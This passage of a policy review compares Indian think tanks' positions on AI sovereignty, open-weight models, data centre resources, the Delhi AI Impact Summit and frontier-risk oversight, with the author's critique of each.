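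Other developers may well fill the gap. *What Silicon Valley's Open-Weight AI Push Means for India* (Sridharan, 2026) reports that Meta released an open-weight model, Muse Glimmer, in August 2026 and promised to release the weights of a larger one. But a company can also stop releasing open models without an order from its government. Alibaba released its third proprietary model in April, and a column in the Taipei Times (2026) pointed out that giving models away does not pay for training them. Meta will face the same pressure if its models don't help it earn money in other ways.

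The supply of open models is also less diverse than it seems. Kotasthane and colleagues attribute part of China's low costs to distillation from American models. If American companies learned to prevent this, Chinese models could become more expensive or fall further behind. India might then lose access to an American model at about the same time as its Chinese substitute got worse. This had not happened by July 2026, when a speaker on Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026) said the gap between the two countries was much smaller than people had thought, and perhaps narrowing.

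A wider gap would matter little to the farmer with the pest app, more to India's software exporters, whose foreign competitors could use better tools, and most of all in cybersecurity. Kotasthane notes that models like Anthropic's Mythos can find thousands of unpatched flaws in major software, and that India runs the same software as everyone else. Someone defending a power grid with last year's open model may face an attacker using this year's best one. Takshashila is probably right that a lag is fine for most uses, but cybersecurity is a large exception, and adapting older open models would not solve the problem there.

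Switching models is also expensive. Sharma (2026) argues in *Open-Weight Diplomacy* that China is repeating Huawei's telecoms strategy by giving away the models and selling the systems around them. A company that runs a Chinese model on its own servers can mostly avoid being locked in to those systems, but it would still have to pay to change models. The Indian Express reported in July that businesses that had left Anthropic's model were unlikely to return soon, because they would have to repeat performance tests, retraining and regulatory certification. Even with several suppliers in the market, a bank that needs to keep working through a cut-off therefore has to test and certify a second model in advance. Takshashila does not say in its papers who should pay for that.

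Takshashila's strategy still looks better than trying to build everything in India. A domestic programme of the Mission's size would probably produce models that lag at least as far behind as the open ones, and it would still run on imported chips. But the supply of open models could shrink, so India would have to keep copies of the best ones and pay people who can maintain them.

### Carnegie India on leverage and the cost of data centres

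Konark Bhandari of Carnegie India also rejects complete self-sufficiency, in an essay in *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026). *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI* (Joshi, 2026), from the Carnegie Endowment's democracy programme in Washington, likewise calls complete sovereignty unrealistic for most nations. Kotasthane would protect India by giving it many suppliers. Bhandari would make the suppliers depend on India, an aim that Takshashila emphasises less.

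A government white paper from December 2025 proposed treating compute, datasets and models as digital public goods. Bhandari thinks this would share computing power more fairly within India but would not improve India's position abroad. Bhandari argues that India should instead find a bottleneck in the supply chain and build its industrial and foreign policy around it. The government would first map demand for chips, circuit boards, server racks, cooling systems and transformers in detail, much as it had recently required oil and gas companies to report their stocks and consumption.

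Bhandari's main candidate is assembling, testing and packaging central processing units (CPUs), the general-purpose chips that work alongside GPUs in data centres. Demand for CPUs rose in late 2025, and packaging them is easier than making advanced GPUs. India also has a foothold in Apple's supply chain, with $50 billion of exports. Bhandari calls signing Pax Silica "a good start", and argues that India should act early because its negotiating terms may worsen as AI grows.

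Work that is easy to learn rarely gives a country much leverage. If India can learn to package CPUs, other countries can too, and buyers who can go elsewhere have no reason to make concessions. The plan could still bring jobs and exports, but to gain bargaining power as well, India would need a product that customers could not quickly replace. India may be closer to having one in chip design, where nearly every large design company already has an Indian office, though Kotasthane points out that foreign firms own most of the intellectual property.

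Data centres are the other way to bring computing power under Indian jurisdiction. Around the summit, Reliance Industries pledged $110 billion over seven years and Adani Enterprises $100 billion by 2035. These sums are far larger than the Mission's budget, and they weaken Takshashila's comparison with Alphabet, since the Mission is only part of what India will spend. But the promised data centres have not yet been built, and they will need imported chips.

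In the same collection, Adarsh Ranjan asks how much water and electricity this expansion will use. India's data centre capacity grew from 375 megawatts in 2020 to about 1.5 gigawatts in 2025, and is projected to reach 9 gigawatts by 2030. Data centres' share of national electricity use would rise from under 1% to about 3%, but most of the centres are in a few large cities that already suffer from water stress, and a single large site can need its own high-voltage substation. Without planning, other consumers may pay for the grid connections through higher bills.

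Ranjan estimates that a data centre uses 25.5 million litres of water per megawatt each year, and that the industry's total will grow from 150 billion litres in 2025 to 358 billion in 2030. At 1.5 gigawatts, however, the first figure implies only about 38 billion litres, a quarter of the stated total for 2025. The total may include water that power stations use to generate the electricity, but Ranjan does not explain the difference. Local water shortages are a real problem whichever figure is right, because a city's wells can run dry even if the national total is small.

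Ranjan, a Carnegie India scholar, favours stricter sustainability rules for data centres than Takshashila does. Developers can build a data centre in India without a full environmental impact assessment, MeitY's guidelines on efficient data centres carry no penalties, and states compete for investment with cheap land and subsidised power. Ranjan considers the lack of binding sustainability requirements a serious gap and wants the government to set conditions now, before companies build. Takshashila's Pathway paper suggested incentives for renewable energy, and Kotasthane favours better electricity pricing. Higher prices would encourage companies to save power and water, but a company with enough money could still build in a city that has no water to spare. Binding conditions, as Ranjan proposes, seem better suited to that case.

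### Who controls data and infrastructure within India

This section has so far treated India as a single buyer with a single interest. CIS and IT for Change pay more attention to who within the country controls data and infrastructure, and who benefits. CIS's March 2025 reply to MeitY shows that this question is separate from foreign dependence. Relying on medical data from richer countries is a form of foreign dependence, but the land-records programme that CIS criticised in Andhra Pradesh was run by the state government.

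IT for Change asks for a human rights approach to developing and using AI, which would apply equally to Indian and American companies. No text from 2025 or 2026 was found in which either organisation says who should own India's chips, data centres or models. No ORF position on the choice between foreign and domestic suppliers was found either, so it is unclear whether ORF's researchers would side with Kotasthane or Bhandari.

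Takshashila's Pathway paper treats individuals as the owners of their personal data and would let them share it through intermediaries that act only with their consent, as India's Account Aggregator system already does for financial records. It accepts collective ownership of data that arises from interactions between people, citing New York City, which made Uber and Lyft disclose when and where trips began and ended so that it could study traffic. Both ideas could give ordinary people some control, but a person who needs a loan may not feel free to refuse consent.

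The large data centre pledges will test all of these positions. If Reliance builds the computing power, India will depend less on Amazon and Microsoft. But an Indian start-up could still have to compete with the company that rents it servers, as the Pathway paper warned, and a farmer near the site might lose groundwater without ever using the AI. Indian ownership alone would not help either of them, but Takshashila's competition policy could help the start-up and Ranjan's binding conditions could help the farmer.

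## Shared forums and disagreement over AI safety

Carnegie India and ORF often meet officials at events they organise with the Indian government. IT for Change works more through gatherings of civil society groups, while Takshashila relies mostly on its publications. Organisations with more access to officials also seem more optimistic. Carnegie India, which helped prepare the AI Impact Summit in Delhi, has published a largely favourable account of it, whereas Takshashila's researchers expect little from AI summits in general.

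### The Global Technology Summit

Carnegie India and the Ministry of External Affairs held the tenth Global Technology Summit in New Delhi from 2 to 4 December 2026. Its theme was *Pravaah*, or "flow", meaning the movement of technology, data and ideas across borders. The hosts expected more than 350 speakers and participants from over 20 countries, across 10 closed sessions and more than 25 public ones, according to IANS's *India to host 10th edition of Global Technology Summit from Dec 2* (2026). "AI at scale" was one of four tracks. Carnegie India's event page, *2026 Global Technology Summit* (2026), emphasizes partnerships at a time when countries are rearranging supply chains to reduce risk.

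India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, said the world was in an "unstable equilibrium", according to Open Magazine's *AI, innovation and geopolitics* (2026). In his view, technology now spreads too quickly and unevenly for any country to shape the international order as tightly as before. He gave the example of the Houthis, an armed group in Yemen, who have used AI to make up for limited resources. His description fits open models fairly well, but it is less true of the most capable models, which Indian companies lost access to in June because of a decision in Washington.

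Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, Anthropic's chief global affairs officer and a former president of the Carnegie Endowment, defended export controls on a panel about digital sovereignty at the summit the same day. He argued that democracies should stay at the frontier of AI even if this sometimes requires such controls, because models that help find software flaws can also help people exploit them. Business Standard's *India must be at the table in the AI debate* (2026) reports that he also said India must be part of the debate. Taking part in the debate would not have given India a say in the June decision, though.

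Three other panellists came close to Kotasthane's view that India should keep several suppliers. Kishore Balaji of IBM India described sovereignty as control and choice, and doubted that India could or should build every layer itself. Linda Griffin of Mozilla wanted governments to weigh the cost of switching suppliers. Ashish Arora, who runs the data centre company Nxtra by Airtel, expected much of the growth in India's data centres to serve customers abroad. If he is right, the investment pledges will protect Indian users less than their size suggests. All three panellists represent technology companies with an interest in open markets, so their agreement supports Kotasthane's view only weakly.

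Companies also support the summit itself. Its partners in April 2025 included Meta, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and IBM, according to Carnegie India's *GTS 2025 Report* (2025). That edition had 98 speakers, more than 180 participants in closed sessions and 2,002 in-person attendees. One closed session was about the AI summit India would later host in Delhi, for which the report recommends a focus on the Global South, voluntary commitments by companies and an AI safety institute. The Delhi summit did produce voluntary commitments, but companies had already made some at Seoul in 2024, so India may not have got the idea from Carnegie India.

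Carnegie India's agenda, *2025 Global Technology Summit* (2025), lists ORF's president, Samir Saran, on an opening-day panel. It lists no speaker from Takshashila, CIS or IT for Change before the closing panel. Sunil Abraham, who co-founded CIS and used to run it, spoke twice, but as a public policy director at Meta India. Press reports of the 2026 summit also mention no speaker from Takshashila or CIS, though they cover only a few sessions. Researchers from Takshashila and CIS may have attended closed sessions.

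### Events around the AI Impact Summit

ORF prepared for the AI Impact Summit with 22 events between August 2025 and January 2026, 14 of them outside India. *Countdown to the India AI Impact Summit 2026* (Yadav, Heyes and Sarma, 2026) lists Carnegie India as a partner for two of them. One was a December meeting in Menlo Park, California, on cooperation between rich and poor countries. The other was a January event in Geneva on cyber resilience, where India's permanent mission to the United Nations was also a partner. The foreign ministry joined ORF for two events in New Delhi. Neither Takshashila nor CIS is on the list of partners.

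Carnegie India held its own official pre-summit event with the foreign ministry that December, on practical uses of AI in agriculture, healthcare and education (Carnegie India, *Global Technology Summit Innovation Dialogue 2025*, 2025).

Writing before the summit, Yadav and colleagues expected ORF's events to contribute to the leaders' declaration. No evidence was found that any particular passage came from ORF.

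IT for Change also had some official access, joining consultations for three of the summit's seven working groups, though not the one on safe and trusted AI. On 18 February it held a closed 90-minute dialogue with the Australian government and two other organisations about how governments can run AI and digital infrastructure in the public interest. Its executive director, Anita Gurumurthy, was listed for a panel on the Global South's leadership in AI governance at a civil society meeting on 17 February.

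Abhineet Nayyar of IT for Change also advised ORF on its idea for a decentralised data marketplace, commenting at a closed roundtable on gaps in the concept and on practical limits.

### People who link the organisations

Amlan Mohanty and Rahul Matthan joined Takshashila's roundtable and later helped draft the 2025 Guidelines. They also moderated panels at the Global Technology Summit in April 2025, three months before MeitY appointed the drafting committee. Mohanty's panel included Abhishek Singh and one of Matthan's included Bhuvnesh Kumar, both additional secretaries at MeitY.

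A fairly small group of people discuss AI policy with each other in several places, and MeitY recruited from that group. This doesn't mean that Takshashila or Carnegie India wrote the Guidelines. Ten other people attended the Takshashila roundtable, for example. An unusual proposal that appeared first in one of the papers and then in the Guidelines would be better evidence of influence than voluntary commitments, which are too common an idea to show it.

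People do not take an organisation's views with them when they leave, either. Abraham's appearances for Meta are no guide to what CIS thinks.

### What the Delhi summit changed

About 600,000 people attended the AI Impact Summit in February 2026, along with delegations from more than 100 countries and 22 heads of state or government. Singh and colleagues, writing for Carnegie India, argue that the summit made development a legitimate aim of international cooperation on AI, instead of something to discuss once governments have dealt with safety. Their main evidence is the breadth of support for the Delhi declaration, which the United States, the United Kingdom, China and Russia all endorsed. The United States and the United Kingdom had refused to sign the Paris statement a year earlier.

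Singh and colleagues also counted how often each summit's declaration refers to AI safety. The figures below are theirs, except for the number of countries at Seoul, which they give as nine although they name ten.

| Summit | Endorsed by | References to AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | 15 |
| Seoul, 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | 14 |
| Paris, 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | 6 |
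| Delhi, 2026 | 92 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund | 0 |

Counting words is a crude method, since the Delhi declaration refers to "secure and trusted" AI instead. A working group also proposed an AI Safety Commons, a shared repository to help countries in the Global South test and evaluate AI systems. But the commitments changed too. At Bletchley Park, countries and companies agreed that states should test new models before release, and several governments later set up safety institutes. At Seoul, sixteen companies made voluntary commitments on frontier safety.

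In Delhi, thirteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Sarvam AI, promised to publish anonymised findings on how people use their AI systems and to improve testing of those systems in underrepresented languages. Neither promise deals with dangerous capabilities, but better language testing could make AI safer, since a safeguard that works in English may fail in Tamil.

There is a good case for the change of agenda. Most countries buy AI rather than build it, and a summit devoted to a few American and Chinese laboratories gives them little reason to attend. If governments ever want binding global rules, they will need these countries to take part. However, a voluntary text that the United States, China and Russia can all endorse probably requires little of them. Singh and colleagues accept that the hard part is putting the summit's plans into practice. They also consider whether its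 Global AI Impact Commons, a platform for sharing successful uses of AI, will become another neglected international project. Carnegie India took part in the preparations, which is a further reason to wait for results before accepting its favourable assessment.

ORF's events produced more concrete ideas for the Global South, and Yadav and colleagues collected them. Participants in Cairo proposed one international fund for AI infrastructure and another for multilingual AI. Participants at a meeting in Johannesburg suggested an AI Transparency Forum modelled on the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the world's financial system. Yadav and colleagues also recommend coalitions led by middle powers such as India, Japan and Brazil, because the US controls much of advanced computing and China controls much of the supply of critical minerals. The coalitions look more achievable than the funds,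 which have no obvious donor.

IT for Change wants AI governance to include obligations. Its roundtable during the summit, "Red Lines to Baselines", brought together more than 40 organisations to identify the political, economic and ecological conditions that AI must meet to be compatible with human rights. Gurumurthy also spoke on a panel about a multilateral agreement to enforce red lines, the risks or harms that governments agree to treat as unacceptable. The voluntary Delhi declaration falls well short of such an agreement. We found no explicit verdict from IT for Change on the declaration and no assessment of the summit from CIS.

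### Takshashila's scores for four governments

Takshashila's annual review of AI policy, *State of AI Governance, 2025*, was written before the Delhi meeting and describes AI summits and partnerships as mostly places to share concerns. This underrates the Bletchley Park summit, since governments created safety institutes afterwards, although the UK and the US have since renamed theirs and turned them towards national security.

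The review's main conclusion is that "every major power chose innovation over accountability" in 2025. Its authors scored the United States, the European Union, China and India from 0 to 10 on five criteria:

- transparency and accountability, including disclosure rules and penalties
- promotion of innovation, including funding and training
- geopolitical considerations, such as whether a state can secure the inputs for AI and deny them to others
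- societal well-being, including protection from harm and environmental costs
- state capacity to enforce the rules

The paper explains its reasoning for each government and admits that the scores are partly subjective. But it doesn't define the difference between a 5 and a 7, and the same people chose the criteria and awarded the points. Another team could read the same laws and reach different scores. The paper doesn't score companies because their practices vary too much to measure, but the Chinese state and the European Union are also hard to compare on one scale.

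Even accurate scores would not prove the main conclusion. A government that scored 8 for innovation and 6 for accountability would not necessarily have sacrificed accountability for innovation, because the two scales measure different things.

The written evidence is more useful, but mixed. All four governments put more effort into promoting their AI industries, but it is an exaggeration to say that all of them gave up accountability to do so. The evidence for that claim is strongest for the United States, where the Trump administration revoked disclosure requirements for large models and moved to challenge state AI laws. The European Union proposed to delay and simplify its rules but still had the most comprehensive accountability measures of the four. China introduced new labelling duties for AI-generated content and strengthened penalties under its cybersecurity law.

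### Why governments find it hard to slow down

Reddy (2026), in *Why AI Governance Keeps Prioritising Speed Over Safety*, uses a causal loop diagram to try to explain why governments don't reverse course when so many people want restraint. The diagram traces how a change in one factor affects others and eventually feeds back to the first. A reinforcing loop amplifies the original change, and a balancing loop counteracts it.

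The diagram starts from "creative insecurity", a term from Mark Taylor's book *The Politics of Innovation*. When a country faces a military or economic threat from abroad, rival groups at home may put aside their differences and pay for science and technology. Reddy thinks that this insecurity drives two reinforcing loops:

- **Build Race:** An insecure government adopts an industrial policy for AI. This attracts investment and leads to more capable systems, which make rival governments insecure, so they do the same.
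- **Sinking Floor:** Insecure governments refuse binding international commitments, which weakens any agreement they reach. Nobody trusts a weak agreement to restrain the other side, so governments remain insecure.

Only one balancing loop, the Lagging Brake, works against them. AI causes visible harm, the public demands oversight, and governments regulate. But harm often takes a long time to become visible. Companies also lobby harder as investment grows, and once thousands of organisations run capable models, regulators struggle to know where to intervene.

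Reddy sees two ways to strengthen the brake. One is a focusing event that makes governments act sooner, as when the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos prompted them to consider oversight before deployment. The other is better monitoring, which would let regulators respond faster. CIS's open database and the mandatory incident reports that IT for Change wants would both help with monitoring.

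The model is plausible, but it has no quantities, so it can't show whether the brake is slightly too weak or far too weak. A focusing event can also speed up the race. A government that learns a foreign AI model could break into its power grid has reason both to regulate such models and to want one of its own. India had both reactions in the summer of 2026, when MeitY's secretary said that a new law might be necessary and a member of NITI Aayog called for self-reliance.

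Reddy also wrongly writes that the two most capable states walked away in Paris. China signed the Paris statement, while the United States and the United Kingdom refused. The mistake doesn't refute the Sinking Floor, because signing a voluntary statement commits a government to very little. But Paris was not the clean break between the two main rivals that Reddy describes.

Reddy regards the spread of capable models as an obstacle to regulation, which is in tension with Takshashila's advice on foreign suppliers. Kotasthane wants Indian companies to have a wide choice of capable open models. Both can be right, but if India follows Kotasthane, it will need rules for the organisations that use AI, like the tests Reddy proposed for courts, because controlling a handful of developers will not be enough.

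### Views on frontier risk

In 2023 Takshashila's researchers were dismissive of warnings about the most powerful AI systems. The Pathway paper, under the heading "AI Hype and Doomerism", described Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk as "hyping speculative existential threats". It contrasted them with other experts who thought the real risks were concentrated market power and a lack of accountability.

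By July 2026 Reddy was treating the abilities of a single frontier model as a reason for faster oversight. Reddy also replaced "accountability" with "safety" when restating the annual review's conclusion. The two are different because a company can disclose its test results and compensate its victims and still release a dangerous model.

The change is limited. Takshashila was already worried about accountability in 2023, and Reddy does not predict human extinction. The new concern is what a model can do, in addition to who owns it. That seems right, since a model that breaks into software on its own is not a speculative threat or a problem of market share.

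The Pathway paper relied on competition, Takshashila's preferred remedy, to keep AI companies in check. But the annual review finds that companies more often than not put speed before safety because they want to be first to market. More competitors could lower prices for Indian start-ups while making the leading developers more careless. Takshashila therefore needs a separate remedy for frontier models. The pre-deployment oversight that Reddy mentions is the obvious candidate, but Reddy doesn't say who should carry it out or whether it should be compulsory.

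The Carnegie India scholars see the move away from existential risk as progress, though they do not argue that frontier systems have become less dangerous. Singh and colleagues write that the discussion has "gradually matured" into one about trustworthy, secure and reliable AI. They note that today's safety institutes test models for national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological threats, so part of the original concern remains under another name.

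In their summary of ORF's events, Yadav and colleagues report that no universal "gold standards" for AI safety exist and favour checking each use separately. Panellists in New Delhi also wanted early-warning mechanisms for technologies with both civilian and military uses. Yadav and colleagues advise India to concentrate on applications and stay out of "a frontier model race it need not win". This is reasonable economic advice, but staying out of the race does not protect India from other countries' models. Checking each use separately can also miss dangerous capabilities. For example, a bank could test its customer service chatbot thoroughly without discovering that the underlying model can be used to attack a power station.

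No CIS statement on frontier risk turned up, and its March 2025 reply to MeitY is mostly about AI systems already in use, such as in hospitals. IT for Change's red lines could cover dangerous capabilities if governments defined them that way, but its roundtable deliberately moved beyond harmful uses to the wider conditions under which companies build AI. Red lines would also require someone to test models before release. India's AI Safety Institute could do this, but Takshashila's annual review found that the country's AI governance lacks dedicated funding for enforcement.
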